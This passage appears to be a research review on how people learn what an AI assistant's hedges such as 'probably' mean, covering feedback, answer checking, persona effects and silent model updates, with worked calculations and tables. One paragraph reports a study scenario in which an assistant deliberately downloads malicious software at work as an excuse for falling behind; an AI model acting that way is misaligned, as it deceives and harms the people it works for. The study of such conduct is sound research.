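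Players relied on the moderate openings about 5 percentage points less when the confident agent used them. This fits the reasoning in Schuster and Degen's model, where a listener takes "probably" to express less confidence when the speaker would readily have said something stronger. It could also be a contrast effect, in which "pretty sure" sounds weak next to "certain". Either way, the other phrases an AI uses can change how people treat a given phrase, even if they never find out whether its answers are right.

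The published statistics overstate the evidence for this effect. Zhou and colleagues report an absolute *t* value of about 62, but they calculated it from 2,000 resampled averages rather than from the players. With roughly 1,000 choices per agent, a simple margin of error would be about 4 points, so the difference is probably real.

More recent work with phrases has mostly studied immediate reactions. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with an AI that described itself in Italian as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the wording matched the advice's correctness, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Participants had little chance to learn from experience, however. The study describes no feedback, and the wording was a poor guide overall, misleading for seven answers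 and appropriate for eight.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (September 2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley showed 210 people recorded messages from an AI following instructions to place puzzle pieces. People accepted 78% of the AI's wrong moves when they saw its ordinary messages. This fell to 36% when the researchers added precise descriptions of the pieces and hedged the moves they knew were wrong. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. The study shows that people respond to an AI's hedges, but it doesn't show whether they learn which ones to take seriously.

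No published experiment appears to have tracked how feedback changes people's interpretation of an AI's phrases when the AI uses them consistently but unusually, such as saying "probably" for answers that are right 90% of the time. The gumball experiments with human speakers come close, but their listeners could see the true probability.

### What should carry over from numbers to words?

The lasting effect of confident mistakes is the finding most likely to carry over from percentages to phrases, because Zhou and colleagues found it with phrases too. The direction of learning probably also carries over, because the Rescorla–Wagner rule requires only that a person has some expectation and finds out whether the answer was right. A phrase creates an expectation just as a percentage does.

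With phrases, though, that expectation depends more on the individual. Suppose an assistant's "probably" answers are right 65% of the time. A user who takes the word to mean 75% will find the answers right less often than expected and lower that reading, while one who takes it to mean 60% will raise theirs. If both learn, their readings will converge. An experiment that averaged over such users could find almost no change even though everyone had learned, so it would have to measure how each person reads the word in general before they use the assistant.

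The reversed pattern is likely to be hard to learn with phrases too, because people strongly expect "certain" to mean a more reliable answer than "might", just as they expect 90% to mean a more reliable answer than 30%. If an assistant's "I think" were more reliable than its "almost certain", many users would probably fail to learn this even with good feedback.

The speed of learning is much less likely to carry over from percentages to phrases. Percentages lie on a single scale, so a person who sees a mistake at 80% also learns something about 70% and 90%, and adjusting two beliefs is enough to cover the whole range. Phrases have only a rough order, so someone who discovers that an assistant's "probably" is unreliable may not know what to conclude about its "I believe". If people have to learn each phrase separately, ten phrases could take several times as much feedback as a percentage scale.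 But people may hold their reading of a vague word less firmly than their reading of a number, and so change it more readily.

An experiment could test which of these is closer to the truth. Participants would get feedback on an AI's "probably" but never on its "likely", then rate how much they trust each. Their reading of "likely" should shift along with "probably" if they treat phrases as points on one scale, as Li and Steyvers' model treats percentages, but should not change if they learn each phrase separately.

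## Do users learn this in ordinary use, and separately for each assistant?

In Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants found out after every answer whether the AI was right. Someone who uses an assistant at work checks some answers, ignores others, and may hear months later that one was wrong. No published study appears to have followed such users to see whether they learn what their assistant means by "probably". The available evidence comes mainly from short experiments that measured something else, such as how people respond to an AI's record of accuracy or how they interpret a single answer.

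Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, showed that learning how far to trust an assistant can depend on feedback. Their participants discussed five questions about science, logic or probability with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants were told the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

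A few outcomes can be enough to distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. But the success rates of claims marked "probably" and "I'm confident" are much closer together, and ordinary users have to find out for themselves whether the assistant was right.

### Which answers do users check?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use an AI chatbot at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. Those who checked usually looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Most respondents (81%) remembered at least one inaccurate answer from the previous 30 days.

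People probably check less than they say. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had participants answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine and recorded which links they opened. Participants opened a source for about a third of the AI's answers but said they had relied on their own reading of the sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

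Users also choose which answers to check, which can distort what they learn. Suppose an assistant gives 100 "probably" answers and 80 are right. A user checks only the 20 that look odd and finds that half of those are wrong. The user has now seen "probably" answers be right only 50% of the time and may come to trust the word far too little, even though the other ten mistakes went unnoticed.

An assistant's uncertainty phrases influence what people check. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said an AI's confidence would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". In Kim and colleagues' study, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of answers that began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", compared with 23% of unhedged answers. Checking hedged answers more often is sensible, but it makes overconfidence harder to discover, as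 with the confident human advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

Even users who check the same answer may disagree about whether it confirms the assistant's confidence. Warren and colleagues' interviewees, all under 30, interpreted confidence percentages in several ways. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

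Suppose an AI says it is 85% confident in an answer that makes five claims, and one claim is wrong. A user who reads 85% as the share of the answer that is accurate will find the figure about right, while one who reads it as the probability that the whole answer is correct will count the answer as a failure. A user who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may never check it themselves. The interviewees were discussing labels and percentages, but users could disagree at least as much about what "I'm fairly confident" means.

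Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about caring for a plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label or percentage, with sources, with sources and a sentence that sounded confident or cautious, or with none of these. Before learning whether the answer was right, participants rated it slightly more accurate when it came with signs of high confidence (3.77 on a five-point scale) than with signs of low confidence (3.62).

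Once participants learned whether the chatbot was right, the type of indicator no longer made a reliable difference to their trust, while correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations. This is expected, because people use a confidence indicator to judge whether an answer is correct, and they no longer need it for that answer once they know.

The indicator could still have taught them something about the chatbot, since a confident mistake is stronger evidence of unreliability than a hesitant one. Trust fell more after high confidence (by 0.57 points on average) than after low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation the indicator created. But those who saw high confidence probably had more trust to lose. Each participant saw only one screenshot, so there was no pattern to learn. The experiment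 therefore does not show that regular users ignore an assistant's phrases once they start checking its answers.

### How many checks does it take?

Consider a user who expects an assistant's "probably" answers to be right 85% of the time when the true figure is 70%. To notice the difference dependably, the user needs enough outcomes to meet two standards that researchers commonly use. If there were no difference, the chance of seeing one by mistake should be only 5% (the significance level). If there is a difference, the chance of detecting it should be 80% (the power). The number of checked answers is then:

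n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]² ≈ 53

The square roots measure how much individual outcomes vary at each success rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the two standards. In the opening example, a gap of the same size required only about 15 checks of Assistant A, but that calculation used a looser standard, under which a user would miss the difference about half the time.

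If the assistant says "probably" in a quarter of its answers and the user checks one answer in five, the user has to ask about 1,060 questions to collect fifty-three checks of "probably". At ten questions a day, that takes three and a half months.

Learning a separate success rate for each subject takes several times as many answers. For five subjects, a user needs 265 checked "probably" answers. If the user asks about each subject equally often, that takes 5,300 questions, or nearly a year and a half. If one subject accounts for only a tenth of the questions, that subject alone would take almost three years.

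*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that rational users would reset their beliefs when they give an AI a new kind of task, because its accuracy may differ. A full reset requires far more checking than carrying everything over, since users have to start again with each subject. But if they carry everything over, they learn an average that may not fit any subject. People seem to do something in between, since distrust in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment spread only partly from one kind of question to another.

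The size of the gap matters even more than the number of subjects. If the "probably" answers are right 80% of the time instead of 70%, the user needs about 430 checks to distinguish that rate from 85%. If they are right only 45% of the time, fewer than ten checks are enough. Users can therefore discover gross overconfidence quite quickly in ordinary use, but hardly any will check enough answers to discover a small bias.

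Users who change their minds after only a few answers can easily be misled. When answers with a given phrase are right 70% of the time, about one user in six will see five right answers out of five. If those users expected 85%, they have reason to think that was too low.

Delay also makes the outcomes less useful. A user who finds out in April that the assistant's tax advice in January was wrong will probably remember the mistake, but may not remember whether the assistant said "probably" or "I believe". The mistake can lower the user's trust in the assistant without teaching them anything about either phrase.

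### Length, warmth and wording

A user who learns that an answer was wrong still has to decide whether to blame the uncertainty phrase or something else about the answer, such as its length, tone or subject. Experiments show that all of these affect how much people believe an AI, but the experiments measured people's reactions rather than what people learn over months.

The clearest evidence on explanation length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people to each estimate how likely 40 of an AI's answers were to be right. The AI said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Typical lengths were roughly 60 to 115 words for the long version, 24 to 34 for the short one and nine for the phrase and answer alone.

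People responded strongly to the phrases, but they were also more confident in longer answers. The Bayes factor for a difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the factor was over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

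The extra words did not help people recognise mistakes. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the phrase alone, where chance is 50%. Both figures are low partly because Steyvers and colleagues varied the phrases regardless of the model's confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. So people can use an informative phrase straight away, but a long explanation can make them trust the same phrase more than they should.

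Users could also learn to rely on an answer's length instead of its uncertainty phrase. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a single prediction error drives what people learn about everything they noticed in the answer. Suppose a user already expects long answers to be right 80% of the time. The assistant gives a long answer that begins "I'm confident", and it is right. The prediction error is only 0.2, so the user learns little about the phrase. If length meant nothing to them and they expected a 50% chance of a right answer, the error would be 0.5, and they would learn two and a half times as much. An assistant that usually gives long answers when it is sure could therefore teach its users to trust long answers. They would then be likely to put too much trust in a long answer that begins with "I'm not sure".

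The effect of warmth on reliance is smaller. In one of the *Rel-A.I.* experiments, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents that used the same uncertainty phrases. One agent began half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised its perceived warmth by 33% and its perceived competence by 8%, but reliance on its answers by only about 1.7%.

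Zhou and colleagues also report a much larger difference, 30%, between players who came to see the greeting agent as more competent and those who did not. This is a correlation between two things each player did, so it does not show that the greetings caused the difference. But warmth could mislead users in the same way as length. If an assistant is friendliest at the start of a conversation, and people tend to start with easy questions, its friendly answers will be right more often, and a user may attribute their accuracy to the tone.

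Subject matter had a clearer effect in another *Rel-A.I.* experiment, in which 50 players saw the same phrases in answers to questions from five university subjects. They relied on moderately confident answers, such as those beginning "I believe it's", 59–60% of the time in mathematics and algebra, compared with 50–53% in philosophy, religion and law. They relied on hedged answers 12–15% of the time in the first two subjects and 6–7% in the other three. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine good at calculation.

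These players adjusted for the subject, which is a good idea in principle, but they relied on an expectation they already had. If the assistant is actually more reliable in law than in algebra, a user has to unlearn that expectation to see the real pattern, which requires checking answers in both subjects.

Whether a hedge is in the first person may matter too. Kim and colleagues divided 404 people into four groups and asked each person eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. For two of these three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

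| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Willing to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74% | – |

Compared with the group that saw no hedges, only the group that saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") agreed reliably less with the system and was reliably more accurate. But this doesn't show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones ("It's not clear"), because the two groups that saw hedges differed reliably from each other only in how willing they were to use the system. Within the impersonal group, agreement was 85% for unhedged answers and 71% for hedged ones. The drop was smaller in the first-person group, from 80% to 73%, and was not reliable.

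An assistant that switches between the two forms may therefore get different reactions to equally uncertain answers. First-person hedges could also put some users off the assistant before they have seen enough answers to learn what its hedges mean. But Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so there was no relation between hedges and correctness for participants to learn. With hundreds of answers and good feedback, people might stop reacting differently to the two forms.

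### One assistant, or AI in general?

A person who uses two assistants needs to remember which one each lesson came from. Researchers who study conversations with machines use the term *partner model* for a user's beliefs about a system's abilities as a dialogue partner. According to *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023), people may start with a "global" model, based on similar partners and first impressions, and then build a "local" model of the particular partner if they have something to gain from it.

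A user's model of what a particular assistant means by its uncertainty phrases would be one small part of a local partner model, and existing measures barely cover it. Doyle and colleagues' questionnaire has 18 pairs of opposites about competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility in conversation. One pair is "reliable" and "uncertain", so an assistant that always hedged at the right moments might score badly on that item even though its users could rely completely on its hedges.

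Users' impressions of an agent (their partner models) do change with use. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people and a speech agent took turns describing pictures in a short game. The agent spoke fluently to one group and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other. Both groups rated the agent's competence similarly before the game. Afterwards, the ratings had fallen for the fluent agent but not for the hesitant one. The analysis included 56 people, and each met only one agent, so it does not show whether they would have formed separate impressions of two agents. Participants received no feedback on their choices, which suggests that impressions of competence can shift without evidence about accuracy.

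Learning about one assistant can also change what a user expects from others. According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, people revise their stereotype of a group as they get to know one of its members. The opening example can illustrate this. A's "probably" answers are right 90% of the time, and B's are right 65% of the time. Suppose a user expects 75% from any assistant and gives this expectation as much weight as 20 checked answers, 15 of them right. The user then checks 20 "probably" answers from each assistant, and 18 of A's and 13 of B's are right.

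If the user tracks the two assistants separately, their reading of A's "probably" becomes (15 + 18) / 40, or 82.5%, and their reading of B's becomes (15 + 13) / 40, or 70%. If they pool all the answers as coming from "AI", they read both as (15 + 18 + 13) / 60, or about 77%, and will expect the same of a third assistant they have never used. Some pooling is sensible when the user has checked few answers, because long experience of similar systems is a better guide to B than three of its answers. After 20 answers from each, this user would do better to track them separately.

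Some evidence suggests that people generalize from one AI to others more readily than from one human to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, this lowered participants' moral opinion of similar assistants about equally whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans in general. The misconduct affected these judgments only when the assistant was an AI.

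Misconduct is very different from saying "probably" too often. Manoli and colleagues describe earlier experiments that are closer because they concerned mistakes. In these, Longoni and colleagues had over 3,000 people read about errors in government welfare programmes, and an AI's error affected opinions of other AIs more than a human's error affected opinions of other humans. If the same is true of uncertainty phrases, a user whose first assistant was overconfident may start by discounting the second one too. But all of these participants read about a single incident, and none had used two systems long enough to notice a difference between them.

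Users might also associate what they learn with a *persona*, meaning an assistant's name, voice and manner. Doyle and colleagues describe research in which people used more American words with a machine that had an American persona than with one that had an Irish persona. So a persona can affect how people speak to a machine, though this does not show that it affects what they take the machine to mean. The difference between a persona and a model matters because a company can use one model for several personas, and a single product can contain several models. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini hedged very differently in Tao and colleagues' tests, so someone who thinks of both as "ChatGPT" may mix up their hedging patterns.

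The gumball experiments and Mayn's block-building study suggest that people can, to some extent, form separate expectations of two human speakers. Whether they also do this with assistants is an open question. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for tests of whether people update their beliefs about chatbots as models of human conversation describe.

No published study appears to have compared two real assistants to see whether regular users read the same phrase differently from each. The closest is the *Rel-A.I.* experiment with a confident and an unconfident agent, but Zhou and colleagues varied how confident each agent sounded overall, not how often each was right when it said "I think". Players also met both agents in one sitting, which makes the contrast unusually easy to notice. People may rarely make such comparisons in everyday life. In Warren and colleagues' survey, asking several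 chatbots the same question was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

An experiment could test whether people learn about each assistant separately or about AI in general. Participants would use assistants A and B, with feedback, and then estimate how likely a "probably" answer was to be right from A, from B and from an unfamiliar assistant. If learning was separate, their estimates for A and B would move apart while their estimate for the unfamiliar assistant stayed near where it began. If it was general, all three would move together. The researchers could then present A's answers under B's name and in B's manner without telling the participants. If participants judged these answers as they had judged B's, that would show they had attached what they learned to the persona.

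## What happens when an update changes how an assistant hedges?

It can take a user months of checking to learn what an assistant means by "probably", and that knowledge is useful only while the assistant keeps using the word the same way. Companies often replace the model behind an assistant or change its hidden instructions and settings. When they don't tell users, the change is a *silent update*.

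Researchers have measured several shifts in how sure assistants sound, but no published study appears to have followed users through one to see whether they reinterpret the assistant's phrases. The evidence on how people adjust is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments with other kinds of AI and from logs of what people typed to chatbots.

### A month of daily questions

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, all used through ordinary consumer chat interfaces. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, rated its confidence in each score from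 1 to 5, and added a comment of up to 100 characters. The data therefore record confidence as a number and, more roughly, doubt expressed in words.

Mistral changed the most. On 27 September its private mode got a new name, and the next day a "Think" option disappeared from the menu. Mistral's average confidence when scoring the presidents' actions fell from 4.05 in the 14 days before the change to 2.92 in the 16 days after it. Its confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it. Its comments also grew from about 31 characters to 90.

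Claude Opus 5's hedging changed only briefly. On five days between 15 and 21 September, 12.5% of its comments on the presidents' actions contained words such as "uncertain", "contested" or "too early", compared with 6.2% on the other four days before 22 September. The figures were the same at both effort settings. Its numerical confidence also fell by about half a point out of five on those five days. Nothing in the interface showed the change. The word count is only a rough measure of hedging, because some of the words, such as "contested", describe disagreement among people rather than the model's own doubt. The fall in confidence makes a real change in expressed certainty more likely.

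An assistant can also change without sounding less sure, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. On six days, it gave August 2026 instead of January 2026 as the end of its training data. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days, but its confidence in its scores for the presidents' actions did not reliably differ.

Vasilyev used permutation tests to check whether such differences were just day-to-day noise. For Mistral, this meant shuffling the 30 days into random "before" and "after" groups a million times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. For confidence, they did so in fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles.

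The Opus result needs more care because Vasilyev found the five unusual days by looking at the data, and days chosen for being unusual will differ from the rest even if the variation is only chance. The test therefore compared all nine days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days from then on. Even with four ordinary days in the earlier group, 11 of the 12 measures differed reliably, including the share of doubtful comments at both settings.

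The causes are only partly known. Mistral said in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new version of its service, but it does not state which model the service now uses. Opus's two effort settings changed together, which suggests a shared cause. Anthropic's published system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) did not change during the month, and the episode remains unexplained. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was running under Sonnet's name.

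A company can change an assistant's hedging without a new model. In their tests, Tao and colleagues changed Claude Sonnet 4's hedging just by adding an instruction.

### Would users notice?

A user who read Opus's comments during that week would have had little chance of noticing the extra doubt. By the same statistical standards as the earlier calculation of how many answers a user must check, telling 12.5% from 6.2% takes about 330 comments from before the change and 330 from after. At ten questions a day, that is a month of reading for each set, but the episode lasted only a week. Mistral's drop of more than a point out of five would be easier to spot, but only for users who ask for a score.

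Even people who are looking for a change can miss a large one. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, using one of two facial recognition models from Microsoft. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20. Participants did eight searches and, after each one but the first, said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

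In a study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. The paper says that participants were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but they were simply inclined to say that the model had changed.

Participants nearly always had a new photograph for each search, so the results would have looked different even with the same model. Users of an assistant have the same problem. Someone who moves from chemistry questions to local history may see more hedges, and can easily misjudge whether the cause is an update or a harder subject.

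### Changes from version to version

Vasilyev's month may be part of a longer trend. *Changing Tunes* (2026) reports on a study in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers became less certain and more hedged over time.

Both studies asked about politics, where companies have particular reasons to make their assistants cautious, so the same trend may not hold for questions about tax or medicine. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the answers. Some of the shifts matched announced updates, and others had no known explanation.

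Research on essay marking offers related evidence. A marker that becomes stricter gives the same essay a lower mark, much as an assistant that raises its thresholds expresses the same degree of belief with a weaker phrase. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, as markers of 977 Portuguese essays. The two models differed in strictness in all five pairs, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The versions were openly numbered, so these were not silent updates, and the study measured marks rather than hedges.

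A teacher who knew that the new version marked 133 points lower could add 133 points to every mark. But Sunkavalli found that in four of the five pairs, the models' agreement with human markers also changed, and adding a fixed number of points can't correct that. If hedging changes in the same way, an update that makes an assistant more cautious will often also change how well its caution matches its mistakes.

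Hedging may be especially likely to change because the people who build products on these models rarely specify it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. Models often met a requirement even when the prompt left it out, but an update was then almost twice as likely to reduce how often they met it by more than 20% as when the prompt stated it. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. A prompt that doesn't mention hedging also leaves it to the model's defaults.

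### Why more hedging may not change what a hedge means

None of these studies shows that the meaning of any phrase changed for users. For a user deciding whether to act on an answer, "probably" means the share of "probably" answers that are right. That share can change independently of how often an assistant says "probably". Vasilyev's questions had no right answers to compare with, so Vasilyev could not tell whether the share had changed.

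The table shows an assistant that answers 100 questions before and after three different updates. All the figures are invented.

| | Unhedged answers | Right | "Probably" answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 60 | 95% | 40 | 75% |
| It needs to be surer to leave out the hedge | 40 | 100% | 60 | 78% |
| It is unsure about more questions | 40 | 95% | 60 | 75% |
| It makes more mistakes when it says "probably" | 60 | 95% | 40 | 60% |

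Suppose an update makes the assistant require more confidence before it states an answer without a hedge. It now adds "probably" to 20 answers it used to state plainly, 17 of which are right. The answers themselves haven't changed, but both the plain answers and the "probably" answers are now right more often as groups. Users who rely on past experience will trust "probably" slightly too little.

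If an update makes the assistant unsure about more questions, users see correspondingly more hedges. They have to check more answers, but what they learned about each kind of statement still holds. If the update instead makes the assistant wrong more often when it says "probably", users see no extra hedges and will rely on the word far too much. A company or researcher who only counted hedges would miss this dangerous change and raise a false alarm about the first.

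### What a change costs someone who has adapted

We can calculate the harm a switch would do from the settings that Li and Steyvers published for their experiment with percentages. Nobody switched the AI's pattern partway through that experiment, so the figures below were not observed in people.

On the log odds scale, the overconfident AI's confidence was centred on 2 when it was right and on 0 when it was wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The best cutoff is halfway between them, at 1, or 73% confidence. A user who accepts every answer above 73% and rejects the rest judges almost 98% of the answers correctly, because both centres are two standard deviations from the cutoff.

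Now suppose that an update gives the AI the standard pattern, where the centres are 1 and −1. The AI is right as often as before, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. But the centre for right answers now lies exactly on the user's cutoff, so the user rejects half of them. The user still rejects practically all the wrong answers. Right and wrong answers are equally common, so accuracy becomes:

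½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75%

It stays there until the user lowers the cutoff. Participants saw confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and with that rounding the fall is from about 97% to 71%.

How much a user loses depends on how closely they had adapted. The middle row of the next table uses the average beliefs of participants after 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, which imply a cutoff of about 66%. The row is calculated as if they always applied this cutoff, which makes them more accurate than the real participants were.

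| User's cutoff | Accuracy with the overconfident AI | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (perfectly adapted) | 98% | 75% |
| 66% (average participant) | 95% | 87% |
| 50% (takes confidence at face value) | 75% | 98% |

An update that improves an assistant's calibration can help new users and hurt experienced ones. When this happens, the user who had adapted perfectly to the old version loses the most, while the user who had learned nothing gains, because the AI's confidence now matches what that user always assumed.

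In the opposite switch, someone who has learned the standard pattern and then uses the overconfident AI also drops from 98% to 75%, but this time by accepting half of the wrong answers. Outside an experiment, these mistakes may be more harmful, but they are also more likely to be noticed. A user who ignores an answer because the assistant has started to sound unsure may never learn that it was right.

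Smaller changes reduce the user's accuracy much less. If the AI moved only halfway from the overconfident pattern to the standard one, the perfectly adapted user would still judge 92% of the answers correctly.

Users of most current assistants would probably also lose less, because those assistants' confidence is a weaker guide to begin with. If the AI's confidence in Li and Steyvers' task were spread widely enough to be only as good a guide as GPT-5 mini's hedging in Tao and colleagues' test with plain questions, the best possible accuracy would be 69%, and the full switch would lower it only to 67%. So the drop to 75% shows what an update could do to users of an assistant with very informative hedging.

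### When a better AI makes people do worse

An update can also hurt users by changing which questions the AI gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so her decisions may get worse even though the AI is more accurate.

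In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. A player could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or have the game work out the answer, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when the AI was wrong, for example on all blue squares. The AI didn't state how confident it was, so the experiment is indirect evidence about hedging.

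After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update added no new kinds of mistake, so an AI that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small ones. These players did better than before. In another group, the AI began to fail on objects it used to get right, and players did worse than people whose AI had received no update. The results of the players in this second group stabilised after they had relearned the AI's weaknesses.

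Bansal and colleagues measure this property of an update with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new mistakes. Suppose the old version is right on 80 objects out of 100 and the new one on 85. If the new version is right on all 80 that the old one got right, the score is 80/80, or 1. If all 15 of its mistakes fall among those 80, the score is 65/80, or 0.81.

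That difference can greatly change what a player earns in the game. A player who knows the old version perfectly accepts its 80 right answers and earns $3.20. If the player accepts the same 80 objects after the less compatible update, 65 answers are right and earn $2.60, but 15 are wrong and lose $2.40, leaving 20 cents. Someone who knew nothing about the AI and accepted every answer would now earn a dollar. These amounts are again calculations, and they describe the worst case, before the player has relearned anything.

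Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of simple model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six retrained models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. That increase in training data is unusually large, and the models were far simpler than today's assistants.

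A developer can raise the score by adding a penalty for new mistakes during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

Increasing *λ* makes the new model less likely to make mistakes that the old one did not make. Bansal and colleagues found that they could make an update considerably more compatible with little loss in overall performance.

However, the compatibility score doesn't measure hedging. If an update left every answer the same but replaced "probably" with "I'm confident", the score would be a perfect 1, even though users who had learned to trust "I'm confident" would accept many more wrong answers.

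Bansal and colleagues' definition of compatibility for a single user is more useful here. Under this definition, an update is compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The same update can therefore affect two people differently. If it makes "probably" less reliable, it harms someone who acts on answers hedged that way but not someone who acts only on unhedged answers.

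### Do people start learning again?

After an update, an experienced user has to give up beliefs that used to be correct. In Li and Steyvers' fitted learning model, this can happen quickly. Participants who had adapted to the overconfident AI treated its stated 60% confidence as about a 32% chance of being right. At that group's learning rates, four right answers in a row at 60% would raise their estimate above 50%. This assumes that users find out immediately whether each answer was right, including answers they reject.

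Experiments in which an AI suddenly got worse suggest that people adjust more slowly. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people became worse at judging when the AI was right after its run of confident mistakes, and they only began to improve about 25 answers after the run ended.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a lasting drop in an AI's quality. Participants' score for good final decisions was 0.70 before the drop, 0.21 in the first five rounds after it and 0.33 in the next five. Their unaided first answers did not get reliably worse, so the damage came from how the AI's advice affected their final decisions. In an individual analysis of 48 participants, only 8% were back to at least 90% of their earlier level in the last five rounds. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, because the AI's help had become worse. The AI also changed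 in quality, not in how it expressed confidence.

People may be more ready to learn again when they know they are using something new. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed logs from a free website that offered GPT-3.5 and, from October 2023, GPT-4 as well. They removed the content of people's requests and studied only the wording around it, such as "can you help me". Most people settled into a few habitual wordings within their first handful of conversations.

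Among 246 people who used both models, requests in the last few conversations with GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording. The first requests to GPT-4 differed clearly from those (p = 0.000002), by about as much as a typical new user's early requests differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model may lead users to start exploring again.

These people chose to try GPT-4 and knew they had switched, so they may have been inclined to experiment anyway. The study compares their conversations with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who stayed with GPT-3.5. The logs also record only how people worded their requests, not how they interpreted the answers. Someone could try new wordings on GPT-4 and still read its "probably" the same way they read GPT-3.5's.

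### Would announcing the change help?

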